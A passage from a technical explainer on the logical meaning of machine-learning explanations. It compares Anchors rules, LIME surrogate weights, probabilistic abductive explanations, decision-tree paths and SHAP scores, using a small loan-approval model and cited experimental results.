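Readers nevertheless seem to cope well with rules of this form. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26people who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course to predict a model's outputs on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On the census data, people who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43 per cent of cases, and all of those predictions were correct. People who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89 per cent of cases, and 68 per cent of those were correct. The advantage on this dataset disappeared after a second explanation, when 87 per cent of predictions were correct with anchors and 90 per cent with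 LIME.

### Tests of the rules

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on held-out data, using three kinds of model on three datasets (census incomes, Lending Club loans and reoffending by released prisoners). The rules' average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 per cent, and their average coverage ranged from 1.1 to 28.6 per cent. The rules were therefore about as reliable as intended on cases resembling the training data.

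Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested the rules more strictly in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They translated boosted trees into logical constraints and used an automated reasoner to check whether any input in the feature space matched an explanation but received a different class. If one did, they counted the explanation as wrong; otherwise, they checked whether any of its conditions was redundant. They did this for every distinct instance in five datasets, using models with 50 small trees per class.

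| Dataset | Anchors: wrong | Anchors: redundant | Anchors: correct and minimal | LIME: wrong | LIME: redundant | LIME: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
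| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

These figures show that most of the explanations were not entailments, but Anchors rules are not presented as entailments. Under this test, a rule with a precision of 0.99 is wrong even if its only exception is a combination of values that no real person has. LIME returns weights rather than rules, so to test it, the researchers had to tell it how many features to select and then treat those features as a rule.

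Some of the exceptions were real cases, however. In a small example with animals, Anchors explained why the model classified a pit viper as a reptile with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. An exact explanation needed six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

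A fairer test measures how often a rule fails. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues ran such a test in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, also in 2019. They studied binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values. They wrote the network and the rule as one logical formula and used a program that estimates the number of solutions. This let them estimate the rule's precision, which is the share of matching inputs that have the right output. Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99 for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The estimates from counting differed from the precision Anchors reported by an average of 0.34 for census incomes, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.13 for loans. When the researchers counted only inputs that shared at least half of the features outside the rule with the input being explained, the gaps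 shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

Part of this gap arises because the counts give every combination of values the same weight, while Anchors had drawn its samples from real data. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, removed most of this difference by also running Anchors on uniformly sampled data, with the usual target of 0.95. They then calculated the exact precision of its rules over the feature space of seven decision trees. The average precision reached the target only for a dataset of chess endgames, at 0.97. It was 0.94 for census incomes, between 0.65 and 0.87 for four other datasets, and 0.32 for the "texture" dataset. The choice of distribution therefore can't account for all the errors, at least in the version of the program they used.

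Anchors can also include a condition that does not affect the output. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical study of Anchors for text, describes a model that ignores the word "indie". The default program still put the word into four rules. An exhaustive version of the search provably never does this, so the paper attributes the error to the shortcuts in the default search.

### Short rules with a known error rate

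Despite these errors, anchors have the advantage of being short. On the German credit data, which has 21 features, the anchors that Ignatiev and colleagues tested averaged 2.2 conditions. Minimal exact explanations averaged 9.0, and even the smallest possible ones averaged 6.3. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five interacting variables. In their example, an exact explanation of a loan approval lists six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the account. A rule with only the conditions on income and the ratio of debt to income would give the same decision for 98 per cent of matching applicants.

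Probabilistic abductive explanations aim for this brevity without relying on estimates. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, supplied the basic definition for yes/no features. A set of features X meets the threshold τ for the instance v if

> Pr( f(x) = f(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in X ) ≥ τ

where all inputs x are equally likely. In words, among the inputs that match the instance on X, at least a share τ gets the same output. When τ is 1, this is the definition of a sufficient set. A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set that meets the threshold and contains no smaller set that also does.

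This probability is the same quantity as an anchor's precision, but it is computed by counting over a fixed distribution, so there is no δ. Izza and colleagues apply the same definition to features with more than two values. In their decision trees for emails, among cases whose exact explanations had more than seven features, the average length fell from 10 features to 5.1 at a threshold of 0.95 and to 3.1 at 0.90. For a dataset of printed letters, it fell only from 8.9 to 8.7 and 8.4 at the same thresholds. Allowing exceptions shortens an explanation only if some of its conditions exclude only rare cases.

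Izza, Huang and colleagues recommend such explanations in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), partly because they consider Anchors, LIME and SHAP unsound. They raise the familiar objection that one explanation can fit both an approved and a declined application, but this is also true of every probabilistic explanation with a probability below 1, such as {I} for the applicant (1,1,1). Probabilistic explanations improve on Anchors because the reader knows exactly how common such exceptions are in the feature space. The share among the bank's actual customers may be quite different, since customers are not spread evenly over all combinations of feature values. Koriche and colleagues allow distributions concentrated around the instance and extend the approach to explanations with weights.

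### When an extra fact weakens the rule

Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Probabilistic explanations lack this property, which logicians call monotonicity. For example, the approved applicant (1,0,1) has a high income, high debt and a guarantor. If we fix none of her features, the model approves five of the eight rows, so the probability of approval is 5/8. If we fix her high debt, the model approves two of the remaining four rows, so the probability falls to 1/2.

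Fixing a feature narrows the set of inputs. A claim about all inputs in a set remains true of any part of it, but a proportion can rise or fall. In the example, 5/8 is the average of 1/2 for applicants with high debt and 3/4 for those with low debt, so fixing debt as high lowers the proportion.

When a rule holds only most of the time, learning more about a case can weaken the conclusion. If all rows are equally likely, someone who knows only that an applicant has a high income can put the chance of approval at 3/4. If they then learn that the applicant has no guarantor, they must lower it to 1/2. With an exact rule, no further fact about the applicant could undo the conclusion.

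It also complicates the search for a minimal set. For exact explanations, a standard procedure starts with all the features and tries to remove each of them once. One pass is enough, because a feature that is indispensable in a larger set remains so after the removal of others. We can try the same procedure on the applicant (1,1,0) with a threshold of 0.7:

1. Removing income leaves {D,G}, with a probability of 1/2, so income stays.
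2. Removing debt leaves {I,G}, also with 1/2, so debt stays.
3. Removing the guarantor entry leaves {I,D}, with a probability of 1, so that entry goes.

The procedure returns {I,D}, although {I} and {D} each have a probability of 3/4 and either would have been enough alone. Income and debt seemed necessary only while the lack of a guarantor was lowering the probability.

Repeating the passes until no single removal is possible would fix this case. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, call the result a locally minimal explanation. It may still contain a smaller set that meets the threshold. Consider a model with two features that can each be 1, 2 or 3, and that declines an application only when exactly one of them is 1. For the approved instance (1,1), fixing both features gives a probability of 1, and fixing either one alone gives 1/3. With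 a threshold of 0.5, neither feature can be removed on its own, so the pair is locally minimal. Yet fixing no features gives 5/9, which meets the threshold. To be sure that no smaller set within an explanation meets the threshold, one may have to check all its subsets.

In practice, the difference has been small for decision trees. In the 2022 experiments with seven trees, 96 to 100 per cent of the locally minimal explanations were fully minimal, depending on the dataset and the threshold. Even full minimality can give an odd result. With a threshold of 0.6, the minimal explanation for every approved loan applicant is the empty set, because the model approves 5/8 of all inputs.

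The duality between "Why?" and "Why not?" also fails. For the applicant (1,1,0) and a threshold of 0.7, {I} is an answer to "Why?". If we let only her debt vary, the probability of approval drops to 1/2, which is below the threshold. With exact explanations, every answer to "Why?" would then have to include debt, but {I} does not. So we can no longer work out one list from the other.

### Rules read off a decision tree

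A decision tree provides exact rules without any of this machinery. It puts an input through a series of tests, where each result determines the next test, until it reaches a class. The tests and their results form a path. Every input that follows the same path gets the same class, so each path gives a rule that is always true. The rule may not be minimal, though, as in the tic-tac-toe example.

The smallest tree for the loan model tests for a guarantor first and approves if there is one. Otherwise it tests income and then debt, and approves if income is high and debt is low. The path for the applicant (1,1,0) gives the rule "no guarantor, high income and low debt, therefore approved". This is true, but the first condition is redundant, and a reader could take it to mean that the lack of a guarantor helped. The only other tree of the same size swaps income and debt and has the same flaw,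 so a better training method could not remove the redundancy.

A path can contain any number of redundant conditions. Suppose a bank accepts ten kinds of security and approves anyone who can offer at least one. A smallest tree has to test for them one after another. An applicant who can offer only the last kind follows a path with ten conditions. The first nine, which are that the applicant lacks each of the other kinds, are redundant because the tenth alone guarantees approval.

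Trees learned from data have the same problem. In the 2022 experiments, the average path for census incomes tested 10.7 features, while the smallest exact explanations had 6.8. For printed letters, the figures were 11.8 and 8.2. For the "texture" dataset, they were only slightly different, at 6.6 and 6.2.

A path can also omit features that matter. The path for applicant (1,1,1) tests only for a guarantor, so it leaves out her income and low debt, which would also have been enough. Izza and colleagues criticise Anchors because many of the features in its rules (more than 80 per cent for "texture") were not on the instance's path. The loan tree shows that such features can still be relevant, so the rules' low precision is better evidence against them.

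Researchers disagree about how redundant paths should affect the choice of model. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-risk applications should use trees and other interpretable models instead of complex models that need a separate explanation. One argument for trees is that anyone can read the whole model and check each rule against it, whereas an explanation from LIME or Anchors may misdescribe the model. Marques-Silva replied in 2022 that even interpretable models can provide "arbitrarily redundant" explanations, so they need explaining too. In his 2026 overview, he calls the proposals to use interpretable models "largely discredited".

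The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A path accurately describes how the tree reached its decision, but it doesn't show which conditions were needed. An applicant who wants to know what her approval depended on needs a minimal explanation, and reading the tree may not give her one. This is a reason to simplify the path before showing it to her, which a program can do quickly. Exact explanations are usually much harder to compute for a model she can't read at all, so the path's extra conditions don't justify preferring such a model.

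## Can LIME's weights be read as a statement about the model?

Unlike a rule, a list of weights doesn't have the form of a statement. But LIME's weights belong to a linear model that predicts an output for every input, and we can compare these predictions with the original model's outputs.

### How LIME finds its weights

Researchers call the simple model that LIME fits near the instance a surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues define the best surrogate g for a model f and an instance x as the one that minimises

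> L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear surrogates, they use

> L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x,z)² / s²)

The sum runs over sampled inputs z, and z′ is a description of z in simple yes/no features. D is a distance and s is the width of the neighbourhood, so inputs close to the instance count most. Ω permits any surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and excludes all others. The procedure has six steps:

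1. Describe the instance by yes/no features that people can understand, such as whether a word occurs in a text. For tables of numbers, a feature usually records whether a value falls in the same range as the instance's value.
2. Create new inputs by switching off randomly chosen features.
3. Run the model on each new input and record the output, which is usually the probability of a class.
4. Weight each new input by its closeness to the instance.
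5. Choose K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero.
6. Fit the weights of these features by least squares, and return them as the explanation.

The last two steps only approximate the minimum, because an exact search over all sets of K features would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance. They suggest estimating the surrogate's error on the samples and showing it to the user.

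### A surrogate for the loan model

The loan model has only eight inputs, so we can fit a linear surrogate to all of them. If they all count equally, least squares gives

> g = 0.25 I + 0.25 D + 0.75 G

| Input (I,D,G) | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0.5 |
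| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1.25 |

The surrogate matches the model on three inputs. For the applicant (1,1,1), it returns 1.25, but the model returns 1, and a probability of approval cannot exceed 1.

"Income: 0.25" is a true statement about the surrogate, whose output rises by 0.25 whenever income goes from low to high. It isn't true of the model in this sense, because raising income changes the model's output by 1 if debt is low and there is no guarantor, and by 0 in the other three cases. The weight is the average of these four changes. Likewise, adding a guarantor changes the output by 1 in three cases out of four, so its weight is 0.75.

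So the weights can be read as a true statement about the model, but only about averages. Even this simple reading requires the features to be independent in the weighted samples. LIME's original sampler first draws at random how many features to keep, which makes the features dependent.

LIME would also give more weight to the inputs near the applicant. For yes/no features, it divides an input's weight by a fixed number once for each feature that differs from the applicant's. The table shows how the exact fit changes as that number grows.

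| Each difference divides the weight by | Income, for (1,1,1) | Income, for (1,1,0) | Guarantor, for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all inputs equal) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| ever larger numbers | towards 0 | towards 1 | towards 0 |

With equal weights, the two applicants get the same explanation. In the smallest neighbourhoods, the income weight approaches the sensitivity reading, which differs between them because the second applicant would lose the loan if only their income were lower, while the first would not. At intermediate widths, the weight mixes the two readings in proportions that depend on the width. The surrogate's error at the instance also shrinks as the neighbourhood does, and with a divisor of 3 the surrogate returns 1.09 for the applicant (1,1,1). "Income: 0.19" therefore has a definite meaning only for a reader who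 knows the width.

### How large the errors are in practice

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) point out in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* that LIME displays its weights but not the surrogate's prediction. They recovered these predictions for a model that classifies iris flowers. In about 20 per cent of the explanations, the surrogate's prediction differed from the model's probability by more than 0.4.

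In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested LIME on 250 census records. The surrogate's output at the instance differed from the model's by 0.089 on average, and 18 per cent of its outputs for nearby real records fell outside the range from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment with artificial data, surrogates fitted by logistic regression had about twice the squared error close to the instance (0.109) as over the whole neighbourhood (0.054). Only 4 per cent of the samples lay that close, so their larger errors had little effect on the overall figure.

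Low error wouldn't determine the weights anyway. Burger shuffled the values of features among the samples, which breaks up their usual combinations, and refitted LIME's surrogate. The feature with the largest weight changed in 16 to 20 per cent of cases, while the squared error on nearby real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Just drawing a fresh sample changed the top feature in 8 per cent of cases. Surrogates with different weights can therefore imitate the model about equally well, and a reader who sees one list of weights can't tell that another would have put a different feature first.

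### What happens when the neighbourhood shrinks

*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) found that a smaller neighbourhood can make LIME's explanations worse, even though a smooth model looks more like a straight line the closer one gets to a point. When LIME explained a random forest trained on wine data, using a neighbourhood width of 0.1, it returned zero for every feature. Nearly all the weight had fallen on the instance itself, and a single input contains no information about how the output varies. The exact fit to the loan model avoids this because it still uses the neighbouring inputs, however little they count. LIME's default regression also penalises large feature weights, so it returns zeros once the neighbours count for almost nothing. A reader could easily mistake these zeros for evidence that the features have no effect.

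The repaired version, s-LIME, samples inputs at about the chosen distance from the instance and counts them all equally. The weights then have a clear meaning, because as the distance shrinks they approach the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each feature. For a small neural network trained on reoffending data, the surrogate captured 79 per cent of the variation in the model's outputs, up from 31 per cent.

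The gradient doesn't help explain a decision tree or a random forest, because the model's output stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the neighbourhood is small enough, s-LIME also returns zeros. Gaudel and colleagues recommend a wider neighbourhood or a rule in such cases. s-LIME also requires inputs that can vary continuously, which excludes text and the yes/no questions of the loan model.

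The width matters even when the model is linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that, for tables of numbers, LIME's weight for each feature is then the model's slope multiplied by a factor that depends on the width. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose slopes are equal in size, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1 at one width, and the second weight vanished at another. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that for other models a weight can change sign, so the same feature counts for the prediction at one width and against it at another.

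LIME's weights are easier to read as a statement about the model when the input is an image. LIME divides the image into patches and hides some of them. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that if the model is linear and hidden patches are turned black, a patch's weight is the sum of the model's coefficients times the pixel values in that patch, regardless of the width. But someone who knows that a model is linear could read its coefficients directly, without LIME.

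Another approach is to use a non-linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which does this and imitates models more closely than LIME does. But the closer fit doesn't establish what a reader can infer about the model from the surrogate's parts.

### Weights with a stated meaning

Koriche and colleagues start from the statement that the weights should make, and then look for weights that make it nearly true. They code each yes/no feature as −1 or +1 and scale the model's output to lie between −1 and +1, so that in the loan example refusal is −1 and approval is +1. An explanation is a list of weights w, which may include one for a constant, that satisfies two conditions:

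- **Anchoring:** w·x = f(x), so the weighted sum for the instance equals the model's output.
- **Sparsity:** at most k of the weights differ from zero.

Anchoring is not a new idea. White and d'Avila Garcez had already forced their regression to pass through the instance, and SHAP's scores add up to the output by design. Koriche and colleagues combine it with a strict limit on length and give the weights this reading:

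> Inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance get nearly the same output.

The relevance error measures how far this is from being true. It is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over the inputs z with w·z = w·x. For a model with two classes, this is the share of those inputs that the model puts in a different class from x. Each input has a probability proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the number of features on which z differs from x. A larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood, and σ = 0 makes all inputs equally likely.

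Every sufficient set can be written as such an explanation. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), {I,D} becomes a weight of ½ on income and ½ on low debt. The weighted sum is 1 only if both are present, so the inputs with the same sum as the applicant are exactly those that match the rule. The model approves them all, so the relevance error is 0. If the rule had exceptions, the relevance error would be the share of matching inputs that are exceptions, so this reading also covers probabilistic rules.

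Weights can also express that two features are interchangeable, which a set of features can't. For the declined applicant (1,0,0), weights of 0.25 each for income and low debt and 1 for the guarantor give a sum of 0.25 − 0.25 − 1 = −1, which matches the refusal. The only other input with this sum is (0,1,0), a person with low debt but a low income, whom the model also declines. Under this explanation, swapping one advantage for the other makes no difference when there is no guarantor.

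This depends on the two weights being exactly equal. If all eight inputs count equally and no weight is forced to be zero, the best-fitting anchored weights for the same applicant are 0.125 for the constant, 0.125 for income, 0.375 for low debt and 0.875 for the guarantor. Income and debt no longer cancel out, and no other input has the same sum, so the statement covers only his case.

When weights are fitted to data, different combinations of conditions rarely have exactly the same sum. In an example from Koriche and colleagues, a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8 per cent. A low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history contributes +11, and no other combination of these two conditions gives the same sum. The statement is therefore that customers with a low debt ratio and a short credit history pay about 8 per cent. It would be the same if the contributions were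 −1 and +9. Usually, only the choice of features affects whether the explanation is true, even though the numbers look like its main content.

### From fidelity to relevance

The relevance error is hard to minimise, because each new set of weights picks out a different group of inputs to average over. Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead, which is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over the whole neighbourhood. It measures how well the weights imitate the model, as LIME's objective does. They prove that for every anchored explanation with at most k weights,

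> relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error

To prove the bound, let A be the set of inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance. Because of anchoring, the surrogate's output on A is exactly f(x), so its average error on A is the relevance error. A contributes its probability times this average to the fidelity error, so the relevance error can't exceed the fidelity error divided by the probability of A. A contains every input that matches the instance on the features with non-zero weights. Each feature matches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), and at most k features have non-zero weights, which gives the bound.

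With five weights, the factor is about 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The guarantee works in only one direction. The explanation that gives ½ each to income and low debt has a relevance error of 0 for the applicant (1,1,1). But it ignores guarantors, so its fidelity error is 0.25 if all inputs are equally likely, and a search for high fidelity would pass it over.

The search can also select irrelevant features. If we allow two weights for the same applicant, "income 0.25, guarantor 0.75" ties for the lowest fidelity error. Its relevance error is 0 because {I,G} is a sufficient set, but her income is superfluous, and limiting the explanation's length doesn't remove it.

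### The comparison with LIME

Koriche and colleagues compared two ways of finding anchored explanations, an exact solver and a fast approximate method, with LIME and MAPLE. MAPLE measures how close two inputs are by how often a random forest groups them together. The tests used neural networks trained on 16 public datasets. They covered ten instances from each dataset, with a limit of five weights and σ = 1.

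LIME kept to the limit of five weights, but its output at the instance differed from the model's in all 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on Nomao. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, the distance from either class to the midpoint between them. MAPLE's output differed from the model's in 84 per cent of cases, and it often used far more than five weights.

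The table compares LIME with the exact solver on fresh samples. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Fidelity error: anchored | Fidelity error: LIME | Relevance error: anchored | Relevance error: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Census incomes | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
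| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME often approximates the model better over the neighbourhood as a whole than the solver's anchored explanation does. When the exact solver finishes, its explanation has the lowest fidelity error on the samples used of any anchored explanation of the same length with weights between −1 and 1. LIME's weights met the length and range conditions, so any advantage must come from not having to match the model's output at the instance. Consistent with this, the size of LIME's advantage had a correlation of 0.92 with the size of its gap. Even with this extra freedom, LIME had the higher fidelity error in 56 cases.

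LIME had a higher relevance error than anchored explanations on 15 of the 16 datasets, typically 1.3 times as high, and tied on the other. The results for single datasets are uncertain because each rests on ten instances that varied widely, but the direction was consistent. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME's relevance error with 100,000 samples was still higher than that of anchored explanations with 100.

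They attribute this to anchoring, but anchoring can't be the direct cause. Unless LIME's weighted sum for the instance is zero, we can multiply all its weights, including the constant, by a single number so that the sum matches the model's output. This doesn't change which inputs share the instance's sum, so the relevance error stays the same. LIME must therefore have done worse because it chose less suitable features or proportions between their weights. Anchoring does guarantee the bound, which at σ = 1 limits an explanation's relevance error to 4.8 times its fidelity error. In the tests, the average ratio for anchored explanations was at most 1.95 on every dataset, while LIME's reached 5.22 on the cancer data.

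LIME's weights can still support a claim about the model if the bank also publishes the sampling method, the width and the surrogate's error. The claim is that the weights give roughly the best short linear approximation of the model over the sampled inputs, with that average error. A developer can use this to decide which features to investigate, but it doesn't tell the applicant (1,1,1) whether her income was enough or whether she needed it.

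### What the repair costs

Koriche and colleagues prove that finding anchored explanations with a low relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Problems in this class involve searching through many candidates and counting over a huge number of cases for each one. Researchers already knew that finding probabilistic rules was this hard, but the proof didn't carry over directly, because a weighted sum can also pick out inputs that don't match the instance. The new proof replaces a feature with k + 1 new ones that affect the output only through the parity of their sum. An explanation with k weights must leave at least one of these new features free, so it gives no information about the parity.

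Minimising the fidelity error avoids the counting but still requires the search. Within two minutes, the exact solver proved its answer optimal for every instance with up to 69 yes/no features, but for only 2 of the 60 instances with 149 or more. The approximate method took less than 0.15 seconds even with 1,652 features, and its fidelity errors were almost the same as the exact solver's. Its formal guarantee is much weaker in practice because it requires so many samples. For the census data, guaranteeing an error margin of 0.01 would take around 10¹¹ samples, although the results stopped improving after about 5,000.

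The method also requires yes/no features, so Koriche and colleagues split most numerical attributes into four ranges, with one feature for each. The limit of five then applies to ranges, several of which may belong to the same attribute. Their sampler switches each feature independently, so it can put an income in two ranges at once or in none. At σ = 1, a numerical attribute falls in exactly one range only 40 per cent of the time. The California Housing data have eight such attributes, so fewer than one sampled input in a thousand describes a record that could exist.

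## Can Shapley scores be given a logical meaning?

Unlike LIME, SHAP needs no surrogate model or neighbourhood width. Each score is a feature's share of the difference between the model's output and its average output, so the score's meaning depends on how SHAP divides that difference. SHAP uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture.

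### From joint ventures to features

Shapley's method starts from a game, which assigns a worth v(S) to every set S of players. Imagine that the players join one at a time. Each newcomer changes the worth of the group by some amount, which may depend on who has already joined. Shapley therefore took each player's average over all possible orders:

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

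The sum runs over all sets S that don't include player i, and n is the number of players. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley proved that only this division has four properties:

- The shares add up to the worth of the whole group, minus the worth of the empty group.
- Two players who add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- A player who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
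- A player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each.

In SHAP, the players are the features. The value of a set of features is the model's average output over the inputs that match the instance on those features. If all inputs to the loan model are equally likely, the empty set has value 5/8 for the applicant (1,1,1). Income alone has value 3/4, low debt alone has value 3/4, and every other set has value 1. The table shows how much each feature adds for each order in which the features can be added.

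| Order | Income | Low debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, G | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| I, G, D | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| D, I, G | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| D, G, I | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| G, I, D | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| G, D, I | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **1/12** | **1/12** | **5/24** |

The scores add up to 3/8, which is the difference between her output of 1 and the average of 5/8. "Guarantor: 5/24" is a true statement about the model. It means that if we learn her values in a random order, learning that she has a guarantor raises the approval rate among the remaining inputs by 5/24 on average.

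The applicant (1,1,0) has scores of 7/24 for income, 7/24 for low debt and −5/24 for the lack of a guarantor. The last score is correct by the same definition, since lacking a guarantor makes approval less common. Yet the lack of a guarantor is logically irrelevant to this approval, because it occurs in no abductive explanation.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) separates choosing the game from calculating the values. The calculation becomes exponentially harder as the number of features grows, and SHAP usually estimates its scores from samples. The loan scores are exact, so estimation error does not cause their conflict with relevance.

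### A decisive feature with a score of zero

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) set out the premise behind the logical criticism of SHAP: irrelevant features should score zero and relevant ones should not. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) give a small model whose SHAP scores break both parts of this rule. The model has two yes/no features and returns a number.

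| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance is (1,1), with an output of 1. Feature 1 decides the matter alone, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1 and something else whenever x₁ is 0. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1}, and feature 2 is irrelevant. The SHAP scores follow in four steps:

1. With neither feature fixed, the average output is 3/4.
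2. With x₁ fixed at 1, it is 1. With x₂ fixed at 1 instead, it is 5/4, the average of 3/2 and 1. With both fixed, it is 1.
3. Feature 1 adds 1/4 if it comes first (from 3/4 to 1) and −1/4 if it comes second (from 5/4 to 1). Its score is 0.
4. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it comes first (from 3/4 to 5/4) and 0 if it comes second. Its score is 1/4.

The first two outputs are the α = 1/4 case of 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. For every α, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores α, so the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large.

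Létoffé and colleagues also construct a model that has the same flaw without the example's abrupt jumps. The model is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. Both features range from 0 to 2, and the scores at (1,1) are again 0 and α. Létoffé and colleagues argue that smooth models with any number of derivatives can have this flaw too.

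The continuous example is less convincing than the first. The model outputs 1 for every value of feature 2, but only when feature 1 is exactly 1. With α = 1/4 and feature 1 at 0.9, raising feature 2 from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Feature 2 counts as irrelevant only because a sufficient set fixes features at their exact values.

Conflicts with relevance also arise in ordinary yes/no classifiers. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) counts these conflicts across all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features. Each function has 16 instances, for a total of 1,048,576.

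| Conflict with relevance | Functions with at least one | Number of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one has zero | 3.96% | 5,728 |
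| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 1,664 |

The first conflict is the usual case, as with the second loan applicant. The more serious conflicts look more common when counted by function than by instance, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 instances shows the conflict. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most about a tenth of instances, and ranks first in fewer than two in a thousand. These figures weight every function equally, but trained models are not a random sample of functions.

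### What can be said for the scores

Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik (2025) acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP but defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries in science and business. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva quote this defence in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) and answer that popularity can't establish rigour. Useful leads, like the one LIME gave with the word "Posting", don't settle what the scores mean.

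A better defence is that the scores do exactly what they are defined to do. In the counterexample, the output exceeds the average by 1/4, and SHAP divides this 1/4 among the features using Shapley's rule. The scores satisfy all four properties. The third requires a zero score only for a feature that adds nothing to any set, and feature 2 adds something, since fixing it alone raises the average from 3/4 to 5/4. On this view, the counterexample shows only that a SHAP score doesn't measure relevance.

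In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider the objection that the two measures may not be comparable. They reply that an irrelevant feature plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction, so it should have no importance. They support this by proving that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example if and only if it is relevant. An adversarial example is an input that gets a different output, and it is minimal if no smaller selection of its changes would also change the output. But the features that change in a minimal adversarial example form a contrastive explanation, so this result restates the duality between the two kinds of explanation. It gives a good reason to care about relevance if one wants to change a decision, but it doesn't show that every measure of importance must follow relevance.

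We can also read SHAP scores as comparisons. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows how to split Shapley scores into games that each use a single reference input. In each game, a feature outside the set takes its value from the reference. We can then compare the applicant (1,1,1) with each of the eight possible applicants in turn.

| Reference applicant | Income | Low debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
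| (0,0,0), declined | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| (0,1,0), declined | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1,0,0), declined | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each of the five approved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average over all eight** | **1/12** | **1/12** | **5/24** |

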